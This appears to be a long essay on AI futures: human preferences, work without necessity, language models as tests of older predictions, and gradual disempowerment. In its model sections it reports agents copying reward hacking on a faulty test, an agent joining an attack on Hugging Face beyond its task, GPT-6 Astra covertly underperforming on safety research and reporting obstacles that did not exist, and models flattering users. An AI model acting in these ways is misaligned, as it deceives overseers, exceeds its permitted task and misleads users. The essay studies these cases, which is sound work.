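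Later experiments suggest that status quo bias accounts for some of the resistance to the machine. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay, and when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% did. If people cared about reality above everything else, far more should have left.

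Staying may not be irrational, though, because a person who leaves gives up everyone she thinks she knows for a life she knows almost nothing about. In a study published in 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of such attachments. When he gave participants a version of Nozick's original choice, 84% refused to plug in. He asked others about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, and had enjoyed the time inside much more. Of this group, 55% thought the machine was the better choice for him.

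The remaining 45% had no personal stake and still chose reality for the stranger. So the experiments count against the near-unanimous refusal Nozick expected, but they don't support the idea that only pleasure matters to people. They also show that people would disagree about Bostrom's utopia even after setting familiarity aside. They cannot show how anyone would answer after editing her own mind, since she could remove her wish for contact with reality.

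### People without necessary work

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. A team that included Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there in late 1931, when about three-quarters of the village's 478 families depended on unemployment payments. The villagers had far more free time, yet library loans had fallen by about half in two years. The researchers secretly watched people walk along the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women, who still had households to run. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others, and gives them a shared purpose and a status.

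Marienthal is an imperfect guide to abundance because its people were poor. The researchers visited 100 families and classed 16 as unbroken, 48 as resigned and 36 as despairing or apathetic. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, and the apathetic ones had 19. The villagers lost their work and became poor at the same time, so the study can't show how well they would have coped with losing only their work.

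In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser covered many more people by combining 237 studies that compared unemployed and employed people with 87 that followed people over time. On average, 34% of the unemployed had psychological problems, against 16% of those with jobs. The studies that followed people indicated that losing a job worsens mental health and finding one improves it. The harm was greater in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, so money probably explains part of it.

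Shame may explain another part. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. Nobody expects a pensioner to work, and in a society where nobody had a job, being without one might carry no stigma either. Crafts also notes that older people's leisure contributes to their high satisfaction with life. But pensioners can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest, which somebody born into Bostrom's utopia could not.

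Keynes's guess that a little work would be enough has some support. In a 2019 study of more than 70,000 British residents, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that moving from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less cut the risk of mental health problems by about 30%. Longer hours brought no clear further benefit. However, employers were willing to pay for these jobs, and it is uncertain whether jobs invented to keep people happy would have the same effect.

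The research organisation OpenResearch tested what people do with money they don't have to earn. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. It assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups were probably due to the money. The first results, published in 2024, showed that the larger payments reduced labour market participation by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Leisure took up most of the extra time. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had faded by the second.

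This trial is better evidence about modest handouts than about abundance. The payments were too small to live on and had a known end date, so giving up a job would have been reckless. Participants also still lived among people who worked, and they could still earn more by working themselves. Neither would be true in Bostrom's scenario. None of the evidence covers a whole society without necessary work, where habits, schools and sources of status would have to change together.

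### Whether people will still want people

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and one of the trial's funders, expects work to survive in a different form. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he argues that people have an advantage over AI because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and do not care very much about machines. He imagines that jobs in the distant future would look fake to people today, as modern office work would to a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago, but would feel important to the people doing them.

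If Altman is right, customers will pay for some services because a human provides them, even if a machine could do the job better. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. A small share of a much larger economy could support many such workers. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. Machines then raise output to 1,000 and take every job except those in which customers want a human. If people spend 10% of the total on these services, total wages rise from 60 to 100, but if they spend 2%, wages fall to 20.

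Altman's premise about human nature could be true and still leave most people without paying customers, so it doesn't settle which of these figures is closer. People care most about their friends and families, whom they rarely pay, and their interest in strangers tends to focus on a few. Millions of fans can watch the same footballer. The owners of the machines would also have most of the money, so wages would depend on what a fairly small group liked to buy.

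The claim that people care little about machines is already doubtful. In August 2025, two months after Altman's essay, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users mourned the model as a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. In his Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom wonders whether a generation that grew up with artificial companions would see the preference for human company as a hang-up of older people. Some of those companions might also be conscious. Chace points out that conscious machines could then compete even for jobs where customers insist on a conscious worker.

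## Language models as a test of predictions about artificial minds

Bostrom's paperclip machine gets its goal from programmers, and Hanson's ems get theirs from scanned brains. The leading AI systems of 2026 are instead language models, which developers train first on an enormous amount of human writing and then on feedback about their answers. Researchers can now test some old predictions about artificial minds by running experiments on these models.

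### How training on text could make a machine humanlike

In the first stage, *pre-training*, the model receives part of a document and gives a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. A program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Predicting a story well requires more than knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which David's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what David wants, what his colleague believes, and how people act when ambition conflicts with friendship.

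In *post-training*, people or other models grade the model's answers, and a program adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones graded highly. Graders tend to prefer polite, confident and sympathetic answers, so this stage can make the model's manner more human and more flattering. Neither stage gives the model a childhood or a body, and the model did not evolve by natural selection.

A language model can behave like a person while using a different mechanism. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum's approximate size, another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the textbook explanation of carrying the one, which it had learned from people without learning to add that way.

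### Judging a machine by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the mistake of dismissing a model's success because it did not reach the answer as a human would. Concluding that Haiku cannot really add would be an example. On their view, an unfamiliar method is a real ability to add if it is general enough to work on new sums. Memorising a long list of sums would not qualify, because the model would fail on a sum that wasn't in the list.

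They call the other mistake *auxiliary oversight*, which is taking a model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability when something unrelated to the ability got in the way. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. Too little computation can also hide an ability. One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big." It preferred "jars" after a few internal steps of processing and "glow sticks" after more.

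Defenders of a model's abilities could always blame its failures on something else, so those explanations need testing too. Models that did well on puzzles about sequences of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models could not reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new puzzles required counting, which the models did badly. Giving a model a program that counts would help to settle the dispute, because its score should recover if the defenders are right.

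Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, worry about the opposite bias. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms is common and spreading. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but think some hold research back, such as the assumption that a model has to reason in ordinary language. Their view is compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's, since both pairs object to treating the human way of doing something as the default.

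### A model trained to predict human choices

The largest study of how closely language models resemble people is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in 2025. The researchers put 160 psychology experiments into words, along with 10.7 million choices made by 60,092 people. The tasks included gambling on machines with unknown payoffs and remembering lists. The researchers then added parameters to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, equal to 0.15% of its original number, and trained them to predict the choices. They held out the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

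The score for each choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% (e^−0.44). Models that psychologists built for particular tasks averaged 0.56, or about 57%. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare the two. It also did better when they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and it improved on Llama at logical reasoning, which they had left out of its training. But in a game of guessing the choices of either people or an artificial player, it was right 64% of the time about people and only 35% about the artificial player. Human participants had shown the same pattern.

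Centaur is humanlike because researchers trained it to be. Llama without that extra training is better evidence about ordinary language models. Its average score was 0.58, almost matching the specialised theories. So human writing seems to contain a good deal of information about how people choose, even in laboratory games that few people write about.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that Centaur's success does not show that it shares the mechanisms of human thought. Other critics have found behaviour that supports this objection. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one particular response, and Centaur often still gave the answers people had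 given to the original task. It had apparently learned patterns in those answers and was not relying on the instructions.

These problems are serious for Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less serious for predicting experiments like those it learned from. Centaur is similar to Maia, the chess program that predicts human moves because it learned from human games. For scenarios of the future, the difference between predicting people and being like them is more important. A detective may predict a burglar's next target well without wanting to steal. A machine could likewise understand human motives very well and have quite different ones, or none.

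### Whether models have preferences of their own

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for a model's own motives in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life, and checked whether the answers fitted a single scale of value. In their method, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing A over B is

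P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are one unit apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time.

One sign of incoherence is a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in under 1% of sets for the largest models, and concluded that models' values become more coherent as they become more capable. Some of these values were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, which OpenAI presumably never intended.

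Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in the same year that such results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Much of GPT-4o's apparent preference between nationalities disappeared when they allowed it to be indifferent. A person forced to choose between two strangers' lives will also name one, and it would be unfair to base a theory of that person's values on the answer.

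If the coherence is real, it makes the models less like people, who are often inconsistent, and more like the idealised agent of economic theory that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, which has one stable scale of values. The finding would support their expectation that more capable systems have more consistent goals, although the goals here came from training that includes human text. The support is weak because answering hypothetical questions consistently does not show that a model would pursue a goal for weeks unprompted.

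### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how models behave in groups. He gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of one OpenAI model.

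Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then showed agents a record of their teammates' work. When it contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. This looks a lot like human conformity. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who heard a group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line went along with it about a third of the time, and much less often if one other person dissented. Dissent also reduced cheating among Vaid's agents. In one experiment, 61 of 80 cheated after seeing a cheat, but 12 did when an honest agent had posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

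A simpler explanation is that the record showed them a working solution. Vaid's experiments partly separate the effect of approval from that of seeing a method, and both seem to matter. Approval alone does not explain the cheating, since 59 of 172 agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. But adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which a method alone does not explain. The approval that mattered was not very social, though. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the cheat had no effect (53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 without), while a single sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

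Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests another cause. Developers train agents to work for and alongside other agents, which may teach them to do what their peers ask and copy what their peers do. One agent in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking. A person might reason this way out of fear of standing alone, but a habit learned in training would be enough to explain it in a machine.

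The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study of agents writing proofs in which cheating spread widely, but about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, checking for fake proofs and warning others. Conformity therefore varies among machines that learn from human text, and it does not always persist. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated more on a second problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes.

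### A model that does worse work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a finding that is harder to describe in human terms. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist when they used it for AI safety research. They built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks looked like safety research and 16% when they looked like capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

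IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the steps by which OpenAI tried to explain the difference:

| Runs that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those whose written reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

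A comparable human would be an employee who dislikes an assignment and does it badly instead of refusing. Some safety research looks unpleasant out of context, since it can involve training other models to misbehave. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits squeamishness better than a plan to sabotage safety work. OpenAI found no evidence of such a plan, but could not rule out motives that did not appear in Astra's written reasoning.

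Other details do not fit the picture of a reluctant employee. Most of the poor sessions that researchers first noticed contained no obvious decision to do less. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training that rewards successful results. It disappeared when researchers subtracted one training dataset's changes from the finished model, though they could not show that this dataset was the cause. The runs with ethical doubts in the table may also have involved the most troubling or most difficult tasks, so leaving them out could shrink the gap even if the doubts had no effect. Calling Astra squeamish may help predict which tasks it will do badly, but it doesn't explain how the trait arose.

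### Role-players and personas

The cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in Nature in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. In their example, a person playing twenty questions thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model playing the game need not choose an object, because its answers only have to fit the earlier ones. If the user generates the final reply again, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, they thought, a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. They warned that a model playing a character who fears being switched off could do real harm if it can send emails and spend money.

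Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit Shanahan and others with the idea and add an account of post-training. In their *persona selection model*, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the underlying network but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what Hamlet wants.

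This explains why models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Nothing in the code mentions world domination, but a character who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The same training doesn't have this effect when the user asks for insecure code, because writing it is then merely obedient. Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls such behaviour and is active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

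When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding its "secret goal", the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that training had rewarded any such goal. The model probably took it from stories about dangerous AI in its training data.

Some evidence suggests that the Assistant does not fully explain the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a repugnant one if it lands tails, and had the model continue the user's message. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training typically gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the words the model predicted for the user.

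One explanation is that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the model writes. At the other extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between. A model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to play a well-informed character most of the time but, when the Olympics come up, switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. Neither character lies, so a check on each character's honesty would find nothing wrong, even though the user is misled. Marks and colleagues are unsure which explanation is correct.

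### What happens to the earlier predictions

Bostrom argued in 2012 that a machine that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. For language models this looks wrong in practice, because developers produced a fairly considerate conversational character much sooner than a reliable agent with any single fixed goal. This doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

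Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of aims that nobody asked for has more support. OpenAI did not ask for Astra's reluctance, though it seems to come from too much caution, which is far from indifference to human life. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argued in a talk in December 2025 that strange motives are not enough for their conclusion. An image classifier can mistake a carefully altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable on most new pictures. To predict disaster, an author has to show that a machine will behave strangely in situations where it could seize power, and that it will then try to. Carlsmith added that capable models had not yet been seen reasoning that their values were alien and that they should therefore take over, and said he would change his mind if they were.

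The prediction that machines might resent their work now seems more plausible. The persona account suggests how this could happen even though machines have no evolved sense of being cheated. If a model represents its character as mistreated, it may portray that character as resentful and perhaps vengeful, as stories about mistreated beings usually do. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the Assistant well whether or not it is conscious. They also warn that training the Assistant not to claim moral status could backfire. The model might infer that the Assistant believes it deserves moral status but is lying, and might then portray the Assistant as resenting its developer.

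The results are mixed for Hanson's scenario. Some human tendencies have appeared in machines without anyone scanning a brain, but without other traits that accompany them in people. An em would have its original's conformity along with that person's memory span and need for rest, whereas a language model can go along with its teammates, yet recall 256 digits and never get tired.

### Whether the likeness would last

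Marks and colleagues give two reasons why more powerful systems might stay humanlike. Adapting a character the model can already simulate is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch, and each generation of models learns from text about the previous one, which may keep the role of AI assistant stable. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate at predicting models' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

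But they also point out that programs have learned superhuman chess and Go by playing against themselves, without any human examples. Any goals such a program has do not come from human characters. Language models could become more like these programs as developers use more of their computing power to reward success at hard tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he expects this to be a problem. He thinks a model with generally decent thoughts can learn, under enough pressure to succeed, to bend those thoughts to fit the goal. He notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not manipulate people, but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. In his view, nobody can assume that a machine will extend human principles to new situations as a person would.

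Experiments on present models can't settle whether a superintelligence would resemble humans, because it would probably have had much more of the kind of training that might remove the resemblance. Carlsmith compares the problem to getting to know a brain emulation well, then giving it a drug that increases its intelligence and alters its psychology just as it starts a dangerous job. What people had learned about its character might no longer apply. He would prefer developers to finish testing a system at a fixed level of ability before they give it new powers, but a very rapid intelligence explosion might not allow this.

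Even if a superintelligence remained humanlike, that would not make it safe. Carlsmith observes that people would not feel much better about a human with unlimited power over the universe. If Persson and Savulescu are right that human sympathy barely extends beyond a small group, a machine that inherited human motives could have the same limit.

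## Gradual disempowerment, a scenario driven by ordinary human choices

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control even if no machine tried to seize it. People would hand over one job or decision at a time, usually for good reasons, until they could no longer influence the institutions they live under. By contrast, a paperclip machine would take control because of its goal, and a machine with human motives might do so because it enjoyed power.

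Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. People can put pressure on an institution by withholding what it needs. If AI supplies the same things more cheaply, that pressure weakens, even if no law changes.

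### How the economy, the state and culture depend on people

People have economic influence because they can refuse to work and choose what to buy. If machines do most jobs, most people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. Output could grow quickly while a shrinking share goes to ordinary households.

A state needs people to pay for it and carry out its orders. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. Machines would carry out such an order unless somebody had designed them not to.

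Cultures also depend on people, because a way of life that harms its followers tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful now. AI can write songs, sermons and political arguments without needing followers who work and raise children, so ideas that are bad for people could last longer. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this a great point, though he rejects much of the argument for gradual disempowerment.

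People have often used one of these sources of influence to restore another. Americans who lost their jobs in the 1930s could still vote, and they elected a government that created public works and pensions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that all three could weaken together. People without wages have less money to support political parties and newspapers, so they influence the state less. A state that depends on taxes from AI firms is less likely to restrain those firms. AI-made culture could persuade people that slowing automation is backward, or that machines should own property, which would speed up the economic change.

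### A state that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country raises 100 a year in tax, mostly from workers. Twenty years later, machines do most of the work and the country raises 200.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and workers' spending | 80 | 20 |
| AI firms | 5 | 170 |
| Everything else | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Suppose a strike stops half of all human work for a year. Before the change, it costs the state 40 in lost revenue, or 40% of the total. Afterwards it costs 10, or 5%. If the largest AI firm pays 60 in tax and threatens to move abroad, the state could lose 30% of its revenue. The finance minister now has much more reason to listen to the firm than to the unions.

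Public spending changes too. A school programme that costs 5 might once have raised pupils' later wages enough to bring in 8 in tax. If it now brings in only 1, the state loses 4 by running it and will keep funding it only if somebody values education for other reasons.

This state is not hostile to its citizens, and it is rich enough to treat them better than before. They can still vote the government out, but the next government would have the same budget, and voters who live on public payments might oppose any restriction that drove the firms away. The firms' threat to leave would be much weaker if the country were very large or had agreed on a common tax with its neighbours. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar danger, in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls it a tail risk and thinks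 AI could also bring unprecedented freedom.

### Convenience and competition

The scenario assumes that people usually choose what is convenient, that people who refuse lose out to competitors, and that AI-produced culture can change what people want. Vinge's scenario assumes that people want an advantage over their rivals, but this one requires only that they want to keep up.

Suppose a law firm charges $10 for an AI to check a contract and $200 more for a lawyer to check it again. In one contract in a hundred, the lawyer catches a mistake the AI missed, which would have cost the client $5,000. The second check is worth $50 on average, so a sensible client declines it, and a firm that insists on it loses business. Each client has chosen well, but after some years there may be few lawyers left who can tell whether the AI is checking contracts properly.

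Nobody in this example wants to remove people from the law. A rule requiring every firm to use a human checker would end the disadvantage of using one, at least within one country. Like Vinge's and Hanson's scenarios, this one depends on people failing to agree on limits. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed a similar worry in July 2025, that society could come to rely on AI systems it cannot understand and drift in a strange direction without anyone acting out of malice.

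### How far people defer to AI now

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deference in real use, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. The researchers, two of whom had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Another Claude model rated severity on a four-level scale. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose test.

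Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements, and of users handing over decisions, each occurred in between 0.01% and 0.1%. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

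Users were also more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that many people like to defer. Either way, training models on users' ratings could strengthen the habit.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, though it did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives a figure of 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

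The 400 participants in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) mostly kept to their own views on how to invest a pension. A participant who started 10 points further from the AI's recommendation than another typically finished about 9 points further from it. Changing the model or explaining the advice made no clear difference. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people's willingness to take a chatbot's advice rose very slightly over repeated sessions, by 0.08 standard deviations per session.

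Deferring to AI can also mean deferring less to other people. In a medical field experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot were 5.7 percentage points less likely to follow medical advice, according to their doctors. The doctors also found these patients better informed, so the chatbot may have made them more independent, more confused, or both.

More worryingly, participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) became less willing to admit ignorance after seeing AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The experiment deliberately used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect could differ with a more reliable adviser. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites Shaw and Nave's term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal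 scrutiny. By contrast, a student who uses a calculator for the arithmetic still has to work out how to solve the problem.

Programmers seem to change how they supervise AI agents rather than simply stop supervising them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with AI agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users were more likely to let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often.

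These studies support the assumption about convenience more strongly for personal advice than for money. They provide little evidence about competition, because most participants could ignore the AI without losing a job or a customer. An employee whose manager expects twice as many reports a day has much less choice.

### Whose values count when AI shapes them

Kulveit and colleagues want institutions to stay aligned with human values, but in their scenario those values can change along with the institutions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,400 American adults, some of whom discussed personal problems with a flattering AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. Dealing with people came to seem harder and less rewarding to them.

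Suppose this continues for ten years, and a man who once loved company now prefers his AI companion to any friend. His life has gone well by his current values, but he has lost something important by the values he started with. The values he would hold after ideal reflection might settle which judgment is right, but Carlsmith's objection to Yudkowsky's plan applies here too, because those values may depend on what the man experiences while reflecting.

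Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and think people have to discover their own. They would not count every lost skill as a harm. Someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost nothing essential, but someone who can no longer tell what matters to them has lost something that is. The distinction is helpful, but it assumes that people have authentic values to discover. Parents, priests and advertisers have always shaped what people want, and a man who becomes a monk and gives up his friends may also change beyond recognition.

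It may be easier to judge how the change happened. The monk probably knew what he was giving up, heard from people who disagreed, and could leave. If a company adjusted the companion to keep the man talking and he never learned of it, there is good reason to distrust his new preference, even if we don't know his true values. This test cannot show which future would be best, and it leaves out any interests AIs may have.

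### Owners, honest advisers and oil states

Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages, but points out that some would still own the machines. If AIs earn wages at all, those wages could fall to subsistence because AIs are cheap to copy, as in Hanson's scenario, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a few people rather than with no one. This would still be terrible for everyone else. In 2022, about 42% of American families owned no shares, even through a retirement account.

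David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that owning things is enough to keep control of them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he observes that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. But the way English kings lost power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 and James II fled from an invading army in 1688.

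A better reason to doubt that ownership would protect people is that property has value only to the extent that courts and police will defend it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares has nothing to fall back on if they are lost. Owners would therefore rely on the state's protection more than ever, while the state would need them less.

Davidson's other main objection is that aligned AI would give leaders truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them. Only a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, so he thinks they could agree to stop before losing power themselves. He guesses that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also expects a slow process to give people time to respond.

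A warning helps people who cannot see the danger, but not those who see it and don't trust their rivals to hold back. It also matters whom the adviser serves, since an AI loyal to a ministry may protect the ministry's budget against both the minister and the public. People can also choose advisers that reassure them, a possibility Davidson himself raises when he tries to make the scenario more convincing. Time to respond helps only while the people who want a change still have leverage, and in the example of the state their leverage shrinks every year.

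Oil-rich countries are the nearest real test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Equatorial Guinea has been a dictatorship throughout its oil boom, while Norway has remained a stable democracy. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported that oil and minerals had not generally promoted dictatorship in 168 countries since 1800. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over profits that had gone to foreign companies.

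Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still raises much of its revenue by taxing ordinary work and spending. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. A state that could replace them all would be a harder test for institutions than any in these studies.

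### The dispute of November 2026

Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. A public argument over this idea broke out in November 2026. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, where they see little reason for people to keep driving once the machine is clearly safer.

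Other AI leaders had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote on 22 November that people should not accept one. Altman called a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future "a terrible sales pitch".

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

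Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He accused the Axios article of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a particular task end to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). In the full text, published in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if AI made better decisions. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

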